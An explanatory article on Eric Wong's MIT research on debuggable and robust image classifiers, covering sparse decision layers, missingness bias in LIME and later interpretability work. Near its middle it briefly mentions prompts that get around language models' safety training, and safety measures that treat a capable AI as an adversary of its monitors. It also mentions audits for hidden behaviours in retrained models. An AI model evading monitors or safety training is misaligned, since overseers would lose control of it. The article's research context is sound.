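# Eric Wong's work at MIT with Aleksander Madry on debuggable and robust vision models

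## Debugging as a part of reliable machine learning

Machine learning models often do well on the data their developers test them on and fail on data that differ from it. Researchers in reliable machine learning try to find such failures, prevent them, or limit how bad they can get. Eric Wong, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, works both on mathematical guarantees of a model's behaviour and on debugging, the search for flaws that its developers did not expect. From 2020 to 2022 he was a postdoctoral researcher with Aleksander Madry at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and three papers on image models from those years combine the two interests.

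Wong came to MIT from Carnegie Mellon University, where he wrote a PhD thesis under Zico Kolter on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. Researchers had proposed many defences based on experiments, but stronger attacks later broke most of them. Wong instead computed an upper bound on the error that any attack of a given size could cause. Such a defence is provable because no attack of that size can exceed the bound. In 2022 Wong became an assistant professor at the University of Pennsylvania (*Curriculum Vitae*, 2025).

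Wong's role differs across the three MIT papers. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Madry, 2021) simplifies the last layer of a network so that people can inspect it. Wong and Shibani Santurkar are equal first authors. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) traces errors in debugging tools to the practice of blanking out pixels. Saachi Jain and Hadi Salman led that study, and Wong is third of seven authors. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) presents a guaranteed defence against adversarial patches, which are small regions of an image that an attacker may change in any way. Salman, Jain and Wong are equal first authors. Wong also worked with Madry's group on two papers about transfer learning, the reuse of a trained network for a new task.

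### How an image classifier reaches a decision

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class it can recognise. Most of its layers serve to turn the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, the deep features. ResNet-50, a common image network, has 2,048 of them. A last, linear layer, which Wong and his co-authors call the decision layer, adds up the features with a different set of weights for each class:

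score of a class = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈h₂₀₄₈ + b

Here h₁ to h₂₀₄₈ are the deep features of the image, w₁ to w₂₀₄₈ are the weights for that class, and b is a constant. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. When a feature is active, a positive weight makes it evidence for the class and a negative weight makes it evidence against. A person can follow a weighted sum in principle, but it is hard in practice because a classifier with 1,000 classes has about two million weights in this layer alone, and each class uses every feature.

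The 1,000 classes come from ImageNet, the benchmark used in most of the experiments in the three papers. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest based on it, which began in 2010. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million photographs, with classes such as "flatworm", "quill" and "crossword puzzle".

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet, in which each block of layers learns a correction to its own input. This made very deep networks easier to train, up to 152 layers on ImageNet, and an ensemble of them won the 2015 ImageNet contest with an error of 3.57%. ResNets are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the grid of pixels and combine information from distant parts of the image only after several layers. The filters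 need a value at every point of the grid, so a ResNet can't take an image with missing pixels as input.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) later introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image split into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch consists of 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours). The network turns these numbers into a vector with a learned linear map, then adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position to form a token. An extra token, which belongs to no patch, collects information for the final classification.

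The tokens then pass through layers of self-attention. Each layer updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, and it computes the weights from the tokens themselves. Any two patches can therefore exchange information from the first layer on. Self-attention works with any number of tokens, and each token includes its position, so an experimenter can leave some out and run the network on the rest. The second and third papers depend on this technique, called token dropping. They compare two networks of similar size, the small vision transformer with 22 million parameters and ResNet-50 with 26 million.

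### How LIME explains a prediction

Many debugging tools ask how a prediction changes when part of the input goes missing. The best-known is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It treats the classifier as a black box and, for one image and one class, works as follows:

1. A segmentation algorithm groups the pixels into superpixels, connected regions of similar pixels. LIME can now describe the image as a string of ones, one for each superpixel.
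2. LIME makes many altered copies. In each copy it picks superpixels at random to switch off, paints them grey and changes their ones to zeros.
3. The classifier processes every copy and returns the probability of the class in question.
4. LIME gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original image and σ controls how fast the weight falls off. Copies close to the original count most.
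5. LIME fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the zeros and ones, with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors. It allows only a limited number of superpixels to have a weight other than zero.

The weights of the fitted model are the explanation. A large positive weight marks a region that pushed the classifier towards the class. Ribeiro and his co-authors pointed out two limits. If the classifier is highly non-linear even near the image, a linear model may not fit it. Switching regions on and off also cannot explain behaviour that doesn't depend on a particular region, such as a model labelling every sepia photograph "retro".

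Jain and colleagues use a variant with 1,000 altered copies and ridge regression, which shrinks the weights without forcing most of them to zero. Their variant predicts the class score in the formula above instead of the probability. Wong and colleagues apply LIME one step earlier, to find which parts of an image activate a single deep feature. LIME is still in use, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines how the choice of superpixels affects its explanations of document classifiers.

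Step 2 implicitly assumes that LIME can remove part of an input without adding anything new. LIME can delete a word from a text, but in an image it has to fill the missing region with something, and even a grey or black square can affect the classifier's prediction.

### The argument for debugging

Wong placed the three papers within a larger programme in his research statement, *The Reliability Stack for Machine Learning*, which divides the field into robustness, specification and debugging. The statement is undated, but it gives an MIT address and cites the patch paper as an October 2021 preprint, so it dates from the later part of his postdoc.

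Robustness means that a model keeps giving the right answer when its input changes, and specification means writing down which changes count. Wong calls the result a perturbation set, which for an image x is the set P(x) of altered versions that the model ought to handle. A model is robust at x if it classifies every member of P(x) correctly. Early research mostly used small amounts of noise, because noise is easy to define. Wong's work before MIT had added sets that capture shifts and rotations better, and sets learned from data on lighting and weather. A proof of robustness covers only the altered images that researchers thought to include in P(x), so debugging is needed for flaws that nobody has specified.

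Debugging is needed because developers know a system to be reliable only along the dimensions they have tested. In an example from the LIME paper, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. That word occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-back posts came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so the test could not expose the problem.

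Such flaws reach deployment if tests miss them. Wong points to vision components in cars that do poorly in bad weather and to diagnostic models that lose accuracy when they move to a new hospital. These cases show that untested conditions do damage, but they are weaker evidence for debugging in particular, since a developer can anticipate bad weather and test for it. Wong and colleagues also discuss a better example, a high-performing filter for toxic comments that treated the mention of certain identity groups as a sign of toxicity. To measure that bias, researchers had to collect labels for the groups concerned, which they could only know to do if they already suspected it.

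Wong argues that modern networks are too large and complex for people to understand simply by looking inside them, and that they easily overwhelm people even with interpretability tools. The decision layer of ResNet-50 alone has two million weights, and it is a small part of the network. The sparse-layer paper also warns that explanations of single predictions or single neurons can mislead people about how the model behaves overall.

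Wong concludes that developers should build models to be debuggable from the start. This does not quite follow from the premises, since one could accept them all and still work on better tools for inspecting ordinary networks, or on automating the inspection. Wong's own longer-term goals include a largely automatic pipeline. The case for redesign would be stronger if it reduced accuracy only slightly, because there would then be little reason to keep a model that people cannot inspect. Wong first tested whether accuracy holds up with the sparse decision layer, which keeps only a few deep features for each class. The test was partial because the layers that compute the features stay as they were. Wong lists a redesign of the earliest layers as future work, along with building blocks based on causal structure or logical reasoning.

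The statement also applies the argument to debugging tools. A tool that removes features can give worthless answers if the network responds badly to the removal, so some networks are easier to debug than others whatever the tool. Wong says that this insight then helped with robustness. The patch defence classifies many copies of an image, each with all but a narrow strip masked out, and takes a vote. Both this defence and LIME, which switches regions of an image off, need a network that can work from the visible parts and ignore the rest. In both cases the MIT group used vision transformers and dropped the tokens of the hidden regions. The claim that one study inspired the other rests on Wong's own account, in which he uses "I" for work by several people. Jain and colleagues mention the patch paper only in a list of studies of vision transformers.

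Compared with all this, the sparse-layer paper has a modest aim. It calls model debugging a "more actionable intermediate goal" of interpretability, which requires only tools that help designers discover unexpected behaviour, at least partly automatically, not a complete description of how the model decides. This definition is narrow enough to test by experiment, by counting the flaws people find with the tool but miss without it. But it doesn't include repairing those flaws, whereas the research statement calls for developers to find problems, update the specification and correct the model in a repeating cycle. Debugging can also reveal flaws of different kinds without showing that none remain, whereas a provable defence rules out every failure of one kind but doesn't address the others.

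### Wong's later statements

Wong's first course at the University of Pennsylvania, in autumn 2022, was about debugging. The opening slides, *Debugging Data & Models* (2022), divide the field into failure modes, debugging tools and repair. They list formal verification as a debugging tool, whereas the research statement had grouped it with robustness. Students could choose to audit the debugging tools themselves. According to the slides, the course would not cover how to fix your own model or practical tools for general use, but Wong suggested both as student projects. In a university profile from the same term, Wong said it was "only a matter of time" before an unlucky combination of circumstances led to a catastrophic accident with a deployed AI system.

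By May 2025 proof and debugging had moved closer together in Wong's work. His curriculum vitae from that month describes his subject as "understanding, debugging, and guaranteeing" the behaviour of models, and lists a five-year, $675,000 grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for "certified explanations". According to an NSF abstract that matches the grant in subject and end date, researchers would formally define the requirements for an explanation, compute bounds that show whether it meets them, and design models whose explanations are easier to verify. The last aim repeats the argument of the research statement, but now the explanations need guarantees too. Much of Wong's other recent work concerns language models, especially how prompts can get around their safety training and how to defend against such prompts.

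In January 2026, Wong still described debugging as the subject of his research group, Brachio Lab. The group says it aims for provable methods and works with cosmologists and surgeons, so that experts can use the results.

Wong's most far-reaching statement appears in *Eric Wong*, an undated profile from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Wong starts from a premise also used to argue for debugging, that AI systems may become too complex and too fast for people to supervise by hand or validate by experiment, and adds that the pursuit of efficiency gives organisations a reason to cut human oversight anyway. Going further than debuggable design, Wong argues that lasting safety measures must assume the AI system is highly capable, perhaps more so than the people or programs that monitor it, and should not depend on exploiting its flaws or gaps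 in its knowledge. The adversary is now the AI system itself, rather than a person who tampers with an image as in the MIT papers, and Wong wants to know which safety problems anyone can solve at all under that assumption.

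## Replacing a network's last layer with a sparse one

Wong and colleagues left a trained network as it was except for its decision layer, which they replaced with one that a person could read. The sparse replacement can manage with 20 to 30 of a ResNet-50's 2,048 deep features for each ImageNet class and is almost as accurate. The method has five steps:

1. Freeze the network and record the deep features of every training image.
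2. Standardise each feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The next step penalises large weights, and without standardisation it would penalise features with small values more, because they need large weights to have any effect.
3. Fit new decision layers with the elastic net, a regression method that sets many weights to exactly zero. Repeat the fit for 100 strengths of the penalty, from very strong to weak. This series of models is the regularisation path.
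4. Choose one model from the path. Wong and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data and took the sparsest model whose accuracy on it was within 5% of the best.
5. Inspect the few features that each class still uses.

### The elastic net

For ordinary regression, the elastic net looks for the weights β and the constant β₀ that minimise

(1/2N) ‖Xβ + β₀ − y‖² + λ [ (1 − α) ½‖β‖₂² + α‖β‖₁ ]

Here X contains the standardised features of the N training examples, and y contains the correct answers. For classification, a loss suited to class labels replaces the squared error. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its two terms.

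The L1 term, ‖β‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight is, so weights that do little to reduce the error end up at exactly zero. The L2 term, ‖β‖₂², is the sum of the squares. Its pull fades as a weight approaches zero, so it rarely removes a feature. The L2 term also guarantees a single best solution and makes strongly correlated features enter the model together, whereas L1 alone might keep an arbitrary one of them. In their timing experiments, Wong and colleagues set α to 0.99, making the penalty almost entirely L1.

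The solver applies the penalty as a shrinkage step after each update. With thresholds λ₁ for the L1 term and λ₂ for the L2 term, a weight β larger than λ₁ becomes (β − λ₁)/(1 + λ₂), and a weight between −λ₁ and λ₁ becomes 0. Suppose λ₁ is 0.05 and λ₂ is 0.0005. A weight of 0.08 then shrinks to 0.03/1.0005, or about 0.030, and a weight of 0.03 becomes 0. Negative weights mirror this, so −0.08 becomes about −0.030. (The published formula lacks a minus sign here: its negative case should apply when β is below −λ₁.)

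The path starts at a λ so large that every weight is zero, and λ then decreases in steps to a thousandth of that value. Each fit starts from the previous solution, which saves time. The order in which features enter roughly ranks their usefulness. In the examples Wong and colleagues show, the early features for a class resemble the object more than the late ones do.

### A solver for a million images

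Statisticians usually fit the elastic net with the glmnet package, which adjusts one weight at a time. That procedure is hard to run in parallel on a graphics card and too slow for a dataset as large as ImageNet. The usual deep learning optimisers run on graphics cards but work poorly with the L1 term because it has a kink at zero. One such method took about four hours to fit a single penalty strength on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, and a path requires fits at a hundred strengths.

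Wong and colleagues therefore built GLM-SAGA, which combines the path method of glmnet with an existing optimiser called SAGA. Each update uses a small random batch of examples, which makes it noisy. To correct for this, SAGA stores the last gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest) computed for every example. It takes the new gradient for the batch, subtracts the stored one for the same examples and adds the average of all stored gradients. This removes much of the noise, so the solver can converge with a fixed step size.

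Storing a full gradient for every example would take too much memory, since each gradient has one entry per weight. But in a linear model, the gradient for one class is the prediction error multiplied by the feature vector, which the solver already has. It therefore stores only the error, one number per class and example. For ImageNet, that means roughly a billion numbers instead of more than two trillion. To do this, the solver must handle the L2 term in the shrinkage step, so the existing proof of fast convergence no longer strictly applies. Wong and colleagues rely instead on the solver working well in practice.

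GLM-SAGA computed the path on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 examples in 33 minutes, while glmnet took 776 minutes. On 1,000 examples, glmnet was faster, taking 2 minutes to GLM-SAGA's 9. These times reflect differences in hardware as well as algorithm, because glmnet ran on a six-core processor and GLM-SAGA ran on a graphics card, but GLM-SAGA was built to run on one. GLM-SAGA computed the full ImageNet path in about six hours.

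### The cost in accuracy

Accuracy fell from 74.03% to 72.24% on ImageNet and from 83.30% to 77.40% on Places-10, which has ten kinds of scene, such as "bridge" and "ski slope". Wong and colleagues also replaced the last layer of BERT, a language network, with sparse ones for judging the sentiment of sentences and the toxicity of Wikipedia comments. Sentiment accuracy dropped by about one percentage point, while accuracy at recognising insults rose from 72.72% to 77.14%.

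Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found larger losses in a later replication, *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, which fitted sparse layers with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class on five datasets. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points on ImageNet and 0.7 on a set of bird species, where the networks had learned their features on the same task. It fell by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10, 11.8 on CIFAR-100 and 10.1 on the scene dataset Places365, where the features came from a network trained on other data. A network trained for a task probably concentrates what each class needs in a few features, while a network trained on other data spreads it over many. Places-10 does not fit this explanation, since that network was trained on the same ten scenes.

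A developer could avoid this drawback by keeping the dense layer and examining only the features it weights most heavily. To test this, Wong and colleagues measured accuracy with only the top features for each class (ten for images, five for text), and then with only the rest.

| Task | Decision layer | All features | Top features only | Remaining features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
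| ImageNet | sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Places-10 | dense | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Places-10 | sparse | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |
| Sentiment | dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Sentiment | sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

The sentiment result is the clearest evidence against interpreting a dense layer by studying only its heaviest features. With only its five heaviest features, the dense layer does little better than chance, and without them it loses almost no accuracy. A person who studied those five would therefore learn very little about the model.

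On Places-10, the dense layer's top ten features alone do as well as all 2,048, which contradicts Wong and colleagues' statement that the top features of dense layers consistently fail to capture the model's performance. The dense layer also reaches 81.2% without those ten, so the remaining features are useful too. The top features of sparse layers do not always capture performance. For three of the twelve combinations of toxicity label and model, the top five give only 50%, which is chance.

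### Whether people can predict the model

Wong and colleagues then tested whether people understand a sparse layer better. They recruited untrained annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and created 1,000 tasks for each kind of layer, ten for each of 100 ImageNet classes. In each task, the annotators saw pictures of five features that the layer used for one class, with their weights, but not the name of the class. They chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The right answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability of that class.

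Annotators chose correctly in 63.0% of tasks with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one. Guessing would give 33.3%. They also did better with the sparse layer when the correct photograph showed something from another class (57.3% against 30.6%), so they could not simply have recognised the object.

The study's design explains part of the gap. The five features were drawn at random from those with at least 5% of the largest weight. The sparse layer used about 39 features per class, so five were a fair sample, but a dense layer can have far more features above that limit. The study shows that five features reveal much more about a sparse layer than a dense one, though it would have been fairer to show the dense layer's five most heavily weighted features.

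Oikarinen and colleagues later got a different result when they asked raters which of two explanations was more reasonable. Each explanation named the five concepts that contributed most to a prediction. Contrary to what the researchers had expected, sparsity made almost no difference. They suggest that dense and sparse models often share the same top five concepts, but that these account for 60–70% of the decision in a sparse model and only a few per cent in a dense one. If so, people cannot see the benefit of sparsity from these explanations, because one that leaves out most of the decision can seem just as reasonable.

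### The debugging experiments

The toxicity experiment comes closest to finding a flaw that nobody suspected. Researchers had trained a second version of the toxic-comment filter, also a BERT model, to remove its bias against identity groups. Wong and colleagues used LIME to find the words that activate each feature, and the training seemed to have reversed the bias. In the debiased model's sparse layer, identity words no longer stood out as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the words shown for features that counted against toxicity.

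To check, Wong and colleagues added the word "christianity" to the end of sentences that the sparse model had correctly called toxic. The prediction flipped to non-toxic 74.4% of the time. It flipped 62.2% of the time in the original dense model, so refitting did not create the flaw. The three printed examples all start at 0.51 or 0.52, just above the threshold of 0.5, and fall by only 0.03 to 0.06. Adding neutral words instead would show how much of the effect is due to the identity term.

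A second experiment generated counterfactuals, small changes to an input that alter the prediction. For a positive sentence, the procedure picked a feature that one of the words activated, then replaced that word with one that pushed the feature the other way, such as replacing "likable" with "irritating". The swap reversed the prediction 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the dense one.

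For images, annotators looked at photographs that activated the same feature and described what they had in common, and whether that pattern belonged to the object or its surroundings. They could name a pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer than for the original one. The patterns included a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". When Wong and colleagues pasted these into other photographs, the sparse model consistently changed its answer to the associated class.

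In the last experiment, Wong and colleagues looked for the causes of the sparse model's mistakes. Over 30% of its errors on ImageNet disappeared when they set a single feature to zero, the one that most favoured the wrong class over the right one. The share was 26%, or 5,673 images, for the network they used with annotators. Annotators saw some of these images without labels, next to pictures of two features. In 70.7% of cases they said the feature behind the error matched the image, and in 60.1% they found it a better match than the top feature of the correct class. For a randomly chosen feature, the figures were 16.6% and 10.6%. Many errors therefore have a cause that people can see, such as a pattern that is in the photograph but belongs to another class.

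This diagnoses the error but doesn't yet repair it. Finding the feature requires knowing the correct label, and switching it off for every image could break other predictions. Oikarinen and colleagues tried repairs on a sparse model with named features. They made five edits by hand, changing ten weights in total. The edits corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. They chose the edits for their effect on the same validation images, so the gain on new images may be even smaller.

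### A new model with old features

A network with a sparse decision layer is a new model, so what people learn from its weights is true of the deployed system if the developer deploys that model, but is only a hypothesis if the developer keeps the original. The toxicity flaw carried over well to the original model, but the pasted fences and water fooled the dense image model only in some cases. The original can also have flaws that don't show up in the sparse model, because it may depend on a feature that the sparse layer has dropped.

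The features still come from the old network, and someone has to work out what they respond to. Wong and colleagues used LIME and feature visualisation, which generates an image that activates a feature as strongly as possible. Jain, Salman and others in the same group later found LIME to be unreliable on ResNets. Feature visualisations of ordinary networks are often hard to make out, so the pictures in the main text come from adversarially trained networks, which have learned from images altered by an attacker and tend to have features that make more sense to people. These networks are much less accurate than ordinary ones, at 61.2% on ImageNet with the dense layer. The prediction study and the annotators' test of errors also used an adversarially trained network, so much of the evidence that people understand sparse layers does not cover the networks that most developers would use.

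### Giving the features names

Oikarinen and colleagues made the same objection, that sparsity does not help if people cannot interpret the features beneath it. They used a concept bottleneck model, which inserts a layer where each unit stands for a named concept, such as "a red head" for a woodpecker. They asked the language model GPT-3 for concepts that matter for each class, then used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to train the units to respond to those concepts. Finally, they fitted a sparse layer on top with GLM-SAGA.

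The resulting model reached 71.95% accuracy on ImageNet, 2.4 points below a sparse layer on the original features, but was about five points better on Places365. Raters agreed with 76.4% of the descriptions of its units and with 65.2% of automatic descriptions of the ResNet-50's own deep features. The second figure suggests that the original features were less opaque than the objection implies.

The solver has since become standard in such models. *Take 5* (2023) used it to fit a sparse layer and then retrained the features, which Wong and colleagues had kept fixed, to suit that layer. *Show and Tell* (2025) combined it with maps of where each concept appears in the image, and *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) also used it to fit last layers. *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* (2023) objects to fitting the sparse layer separately with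 a custom solver, because this requires picking a threshold for each application. Wong and colleagues' 5% rule is such a threshold, and it visibly affected accuracy on Places-10.

Naming the units introduces the problem of information leakage. A unit labelled "red head" can also carry information about the class that its label doesn't describe, and the last layer will use it. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, cite earlier work in which replacing the concepts with random words gave similar accuracy. They limit leakage by restricting how many concepts contribute to a decision, so sparsity is useful here too. They also take the concepts from the network itself, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the deep features as a longer list with only a few active at a time. A language model then names the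 concepts and labels example images. At the same sparsity, the resulting models were more accurate than earlier concept bottlenecks.

### Sparse networks and readable neurons

Wong and colleagues made one layer sparse and left the rest of the network unchanged. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes small language models trained from the start with most of their weights at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few dozen others. For simple tasks, the researchers could completely isolate the circuit responsible. One such circuit closes a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It detects the opening mark, records whether it is single or double, and copies that type to the end of the string. The circuit still works when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails at the task when they delete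 the circuit's few connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) extends this analysis to single weights.

A fully sparse model extends sparsity well beyond the decision layer, but it has to be trained from scratch, whereas GLM-SAGA takes hours and uses an existing network. The OpenAI team wrote in a forum post on the work that this training takes so much compute that the method will probably never be used to train frontier models directly. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports early results from linking a sparse model to an existing dense one layer by layer as a way around this limit.

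Research from late 2026 suggests that ordinary networks may need less rebuilding than this. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputed many researchers' belief that single neurons often mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The result closest to Wong's deep features concerns InceptionV1, an older image network whose last layer had seemed almost entirely unreadable. After ordinary improvements to its architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that most neurons in a related model have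 a single dominant function, though some are mixed.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to texts on two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password cracker and the author of the fourth Gospel, and promotes the word "John" in both. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A deep feature in an image classifier contributes to the output through its weights in the decision layer, and a sparse layer leaves few enough of these to read. In *Part 2*, neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained language models, a task close to debugging in Wong's sense.

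Sparsity is needed even when neurons are readable, because a prediction may depend on too many of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models must keep for each token (piece of text) to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

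## How blanking out pixels misleads debugging tools

If a photograph shows a dog and its owner, a developer can test whether a classifier relies on the owner to recognise the dog by removing the owner and checking if the prediction changes. Many debugging tools automate this comparison. Since a convolutional network needs a complete image, the tools fill the removed region with black, another colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the original pixels. Jain and colleagues studied how this filler affects the prediction.

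Missingness is the absence of a feature from an input, and a filler only approximates it. Black is a popular filler because an input of zero adds nothing to a simple weighted sum. This reasoning fails if the model also adds constants, as most networks do, or if only part of the image is black. The change in predictions that the filler causes is called missingness bias. In one example, ResNet-50 correctly classified a photograph of a flatworm, but predicted "crossword puzzle" when randomly chosen patches were blacked out. Blacking out other patches led to "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". Scattered black squares look like a crossword, so the network seems to have classified the filler. LIME would record a drop in the flatworm score and attribute it to whatever the squares had covered.

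### Dropping tokens

A vision transformer does not need a filler for the removed region, because token dropping deletes that region's tokens just before the self-attention layers. Each token already includes its position by then, so the remaining tokens keep their original places in the image. But those positions could still reveal the outline of the removed region.

If a region does not line up with the patches, Jain and colleagues drop every token it touches. A 28 × 28 pixel square in the corner of an image touches four patches, so the transformer loses 1,024 pixels while a ResNet loses 784. This puts the transformer at a slight disadvantage in the comparisons.

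### Three measurements of the bias

Jain and colleagues removed patches step by step from 10,000 ImageNet images, blacking them out for ResNet-50 and dropping the corresponding tokens for the small vision transformer. They tested three removal orders: random, most salient first, and least salient first. They measured salience with a map of how strongly each pixel affects a ResNet-50's output, and used the same orders for both networks.

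One measurement was the spread of the predicted classes, expressed as entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of images that the network assigns to class c. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally common and zero when every image gets the same class. Blacking out a random half of each image shifted the ResNet's predictions towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while the transformer's stayed spread across the classes.

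The ResNet's predictions also changed quickly, even when the least salient patches were removed first, while the transformer kept its original prediction with large parts of the image missing.

When a prediction changed, Jain and colleagues measured how closely the new class was related to the old one in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. With a quarter of the image blacked out, the ResNet's new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones. The transformer tended to switch to a related class, such as from "flatworm" to "sea slug".

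The shift towards mazes and crosswords is the clearest sign of bias, because hiding parts of a photograph does not make it more likely to show either. A changed prediction alone can be correct, since the removed patch may have contained the evidence for the original prediction.

The ResNet results were similar when the removed pixels were filled with the dataset's average colour or random colours, and when superpixels replaced square patches. Two other convolutional architectures also showed the bias. It was weaker with very large patches and with blur, but blur does not fully remove the content. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what was in completely blurred images.

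The main comparison changes both the network and the method of removal. An appendix separates the two by blacking out pixels for the transformer too. The transformer still did much better than the ResNet on all three measurements, and dropping tokens improved it further. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the network.

### What the bias does to LIME

To see how missingness bias affects explanations, Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight filler colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the patches LIME ranked highest. They measured agreement by Jaccard similarity, the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either.

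Two random explanations, each a set of 20 patches out of 196, share about 2 patches on average (20 × 20/196). Together they contain about 38 different patches, so their similarity is about 2/38, or 0.05. The ResNet's explanations were hardly more similar to each other than random ones. Changing the filler from black to yellow could therefore give a developer a largely different explanation of the same prediction. The eight colours are extreme, though, and do not include the grey that LIME often uses, so explanations made with common fillers might be more similar.

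The vision transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but only because token dropping uses no colour. Explanations can be consistent and still wrong, so this result doesn't show whether the transformer's are correct.

The top-k ablation test removes the k patches that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. Predictions should change after fewer removals when the explanation is good than when it is poor. Jain and colleagues tested each network with four explanations: its own, one from a network with the same architecture but a different random start, one from a network with the other architecture, and a random one.

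On the ResNet, all four sets of explanations flipped predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, its own explanations flipped the most, followed by its sibling model's, while the ResNet's and the random ones had little effect. The transformer's explanations therefore reflect something specific to that model.

The ResNet result is harder to interpret because the test itself blacks out patches. If black squares flip predictions wherever they are, even a perfect explanation would look no better than a random one. Developers could not have used this test to tell good explanations from bad ones, which is a serious problem for debugging, but the result does not prove that the ResNet's explanations were worthless. A second tool, which learns a mask for each image instead of sampling random ones, also did no better than random on the ResNet.

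### Retraining with patches removed

An earlier remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), trains new copies of the model on images with missing pixels so that such images become familiar. Jain and colleagues adapted it by removing a random half of the patches from each training image. The retrained ResNet changed its predictions much less often, and its own explanations now beat the other three in the ablation test. Retraining made little difference to the transformer.

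Retraining the ResNet has the same drawback as using a sparse decision layer. It produces a new model, and LIME's explanations of that model may not hold for the original.

Some ordinary training methods already come close to this. Jain and colleagues augmented their training images only with random crops and mirroring. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 trained with newer forms of augmentation, some of which cover parts of the image with grey. Greying out patches harmed this network far less than it harmed a standard ResNet-50, so the size of the bias depends on a network's training as well as its architecture.

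### The conflict with the sparse-layer toolkit

A year earlier, Wong and colleagues had used LIME to interpret the deep features of ResNets, applying it to the test image that most activated each feature.

The 2022 results cast doubt on this step. A ResNet's class scores are weighted sums of its deep features, so a filler that pushes the scores towards "crossword puzzle" must be changing at least some of those features. Jain and colleagues also found the bias in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the kind of network used for many of the toolkit's pictures. But they did not test LIME on single features, and the damage may vary by feature. Black squares might strongly affect a feature that responds to grids but hardly affect one that responds to feathers.

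Blanking out pixels is less of a problem for the toolkit's human studies, because annotators saw feature visualisations or the photographs that most activated a feature, not LIME's superpixels. The toxic-comment experiment depended on LIME, but it used text, where a tool can delete words. Wong and colleagues also checked the result directly by adding an identity word to whole sentences.

### Masking inside a convolutional network

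Balasubramanian and Feizi developed a way to remove image regions from an existing convolutional network without retraining it. Their method, layer masking, carries a map of the visible positions through the network. At each convolutional layer it does the following:

1. It sets the hidden area to zero, then fills a border just inside it with averages of the neighbouring visible values. Without this border, the sharp edge would activate filters that detect edges.
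2. It applies the layer's filters as usual.
3. It marks an output position as visible if the filter touched at least one visible input, and hides the rest.

Near the end, ResNet-50 averages its values over all positions to produce the deep features. Layer masking rescales this average so that hidden positions don't dilute it.

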